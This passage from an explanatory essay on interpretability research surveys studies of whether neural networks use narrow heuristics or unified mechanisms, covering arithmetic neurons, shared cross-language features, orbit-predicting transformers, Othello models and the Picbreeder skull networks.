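Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. They then disabled all the neurons for one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on sums to which the rule applied, and by less on other sums. They conclude that the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a store of memorised sums.

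That is a fair description of how the work is divided, but the contrast with an algorithm is less sharp than it sounds. Nanda's network also adds up scores from several circles, none of which is enough alone, and it gets every sum right. A set of rules about remainders can therefore be a complete method if the rules fit together well enough. Those in Llama3-8B do not, since the model makes mistakes. It seems to fail because its rules give the right answer too little support, not because it lacks rules.

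The researchers chose the types of rule by looking for patterns that people would recognise, so they may have missed others. The models they studied also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol, which makes it hard to use the school method of working digit by digit. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tested whether models use the same rules for arithmetic in different formats. Three Llama models received the same sums as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. A compact set of neurons mattered in all three formats, and these neurons tended to follow the same types of rule in each. The narrow rules therefore seem to belong to a shared mechanism for arithmetic, at least in the later layers.

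Naganna and colleagues also looked at arithmetic problems that a model got right in one format and wrong in another. They copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. They take this as evidence that the failures came from the state of a shared circuit rather than the lack of a circuit for that format.

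The repair may prove less than it seems to, because the researchers copied activity from the part of the model where the answer is already readable, and so may in effect have given the model the right answer. The experiment shows that the later neurons can do the same job in every format, but the model could still use a separate mechanism to work out which numbers to add in a story about apples.

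*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic. One reason may be that models differ, as the small networks did.

### One idea in several languages

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three languages, the model used many of the same features for the idea of smallness and the idea of an opposite, while other features represented the language. A separate mechanism for each language could have produced the same answers.

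The researchers could change each part separately. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms taken from an English question, the model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language it was using. When they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot", the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. Changing the features that track the language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

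In this case the model uses one mechanism for meaning and different ones for reading and writing each language. The researchers also compared which features were active when the model read translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and small in the first and last layers. It was greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. The sharing isn't quite even, since English seems to be the default language for answers.

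However, a system can hold the same idea in two forms, which makes it less clear whether it has one mechanism or two. Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues studied this in *Beyond the Readout* (2026) using Gemma4-12B, a Google model that reads text and images. The model can reach 52 by adding 17 and 35 or by subtracting 39 from 91, and either problem can be typed or shown in a picture.

At each point in its work, the model's internal state is a list of 3,840 numbers. For each way of presenting a sum, the researchers found 22 weighted combinations of these numbers that largely determined the answer. Replacing the values of these combinations with values from another sum usually made the model give the other sum's answer. The researchers then tried the combinations from typed sums on pictures, and the reverse. When the operation stayed the same, this had only 53.2% of the effect of using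 the combinations found for that way of presenting the sum. Rotating one set to line up with the other and changing its scale raised the effect to 91.4%, but a random rotation did not work.

The result is like finding two maps of the same town, one with north at the top and the other smaller, with east at the top. The relative distances between places match, but directions read from one map would confuse a person holding the other. Common measures of similarity between networks ignore rotation, so they would score the two maps as if they were the same map. Juan and colleagues could see the difference because they intervened.

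The two forms might have matched only because the model was about to write the same digit in both cases. To rule this out, the researchers separated the combinations that affect the next digit from those that hardly do. They then swapped the second kind between pairs of numbers with the same first digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the 5, but in 77.6% of cases the following digit changed to match the other number, so the model had evidently computed the whole number before it began to write.

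### Predicting orbits without gravity

Accurate predictions can also come from a mechanism unlike the one a scientist would expect. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Unlike Kepler's ellipses, Newton's law also covers falling apples and tides.

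Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which should have been easy if it had already been using Newton's law.

The transformer predicted forces poorly. A program that searches for formulas found a different law behind its predictions for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. One of these laws ignored distance and made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a planet's mass. When the researchers instead gave a model the true masses, positions and speeds, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time. They concluded that the transformer had learned piecemeal rules instead of a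 single law.

They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. These networks nearly always chose legal moves. But when the researchers trained one of them to reconstruct the board, it often got some squares wrong in ways that left exactly the same moves legal. The network seems to have kept track of as much of the board as its original task required.

The Othello result supports the charge of narrowness better than the orbit result does. Failing to find Newton's law in a network doesn't show that the network has no single law, because Kepler described orbits well without forces. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence for this possibility.

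They first identified a problem in the earlier design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given the network a separate symbol for each. The network began training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, and it never learned this accurately. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud in its internal map. A network that represented distance so poorly could hardly discover a law that depends on distance.

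Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary coordinates, with some noise added to make the networks more robust. They varied how many earlier positions a network could use for each prediction. With 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal states almost perfectly, but the force less well. With only two positions, the reverse was true. The same kind of network therefore resembled Kepler's model when it used many positions and Newton's when it used few. The Kepler version made better long-range predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

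This changes the conclusion about transformers in general more than the one about Vafa's network, which may well have used piecemeal rules. Liu's simulation was also simpler than Vafa's. Vafa and colleagues also point out that such studies can find a quantity in a network's states that plays no part in its predictions. A stronger test would be to change the network's internal representation of the ellipse and see whether the predicted orbit changes to match.

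### Two identical skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw what looks like the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the position of a dot and gives its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input.

Two neural networks that draw the same skull can work differently inside. One came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Researchers trained the other in the usual way to reproduce the finished skull. The bred network uses the same internal parts to draw the left and right sides. Changing one of its connections may widen the mouth or close one eye, but the result is still a skull. In the trained network, the two sides have little in common until the last layer, and changing a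 connection distorts the picture in meaningless ways.

Kumar and colleagues call a network "fractured" if it has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one idea, and "entangled" if things that should be independent affect one another. Their ideal network has one mechanism for each idea and no interference between them. They suggest that large language models may be fractured too. A model might, for example, do arithmetic one way for calculus and another way for physics, so learning a better method in calculus would not help it with physics.

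Such a model would have many mechanisms, but the work would not be divided among them in any useful way. The skulls show that this can happen without any effect on behaviour. They are much weaker evidence that it does happen in language models, which learn from an enormous range of examples rather than from one picture.

In an example from Kumar and colleagues, GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers three times out of three, but gave 10 as the total of 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese every time. They infer that it used different procedures for stationery and birds, but it might just as well have used one procedure and misread a number. The shared neurons in the Llama models suggest that at least some language models reuse the same parts for sums in different settings. Still, Kumar and colleagues are right that correct answers from a newer model would not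 show that its mechanisms had become unified.

### What counts as one mechanism

One network can contain stored facts, narrow rules and shared steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, uses a stored fact about Texas, a rule for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and a representation of "opposite" that works in three languages. Whether a network retrieves or computes therefore depends on the particular step and task.

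Researchers also don't know how typical the steps they have found are. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The method doesn't explain what determines where the model directs its attention, which turned out to matter in the question about opposites. They published the successes, and mechanisms tidy enough to describe are probably easier to find than messy ones, so the published cases may make models look more orderly than they are. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also much weaker than Anthropic's current models, which may work differently.

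The amount of sharing researchers find in the same mechanism can also depend on what they count. Lindsey and colleagues grouped related features by hand before drawing their diagrams. Naganna and colleagues found that the overlap between formats was greatest when they kept the 50 to 100 most important neurons in each layer, and declined when they included more.

| Comparison | Stricter standard | Looser standard |
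|---|---|---|
| Opposites in English, French and Chinese (Lindsey and colleagues) | 10 of 27 shared features have an important influence in all three languages | 20 of 27 are active in all three |
| Typed sums and sums in pictures (Juan and colleagues) | The same internal combinations have 53.2% of the full effect | They have 91.4% after rotation and a change of scale |
| Clock and Pizza networks | They perform different operations | They carry out the same abstract algorithm |

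Each of these standards is valid for a different purpose. Repairing a fault in a model requires knowing whether the model uses the same parts in every case, but knowing that the same relations hold may be enough to predict how it will handle a new problem.

Researchers have no agreed measure of how unified a mechanism is. In principle, they could adapt the test ARC-AGI-3's designers used to spot similar games, and compare the length of a joint description of the chess and law circuits with the total length of two separate descriptions. They would first have to find those circuits, which is far harder than finding the circuit for a sum. Even then, they could only estimate how short the descriptions can be.
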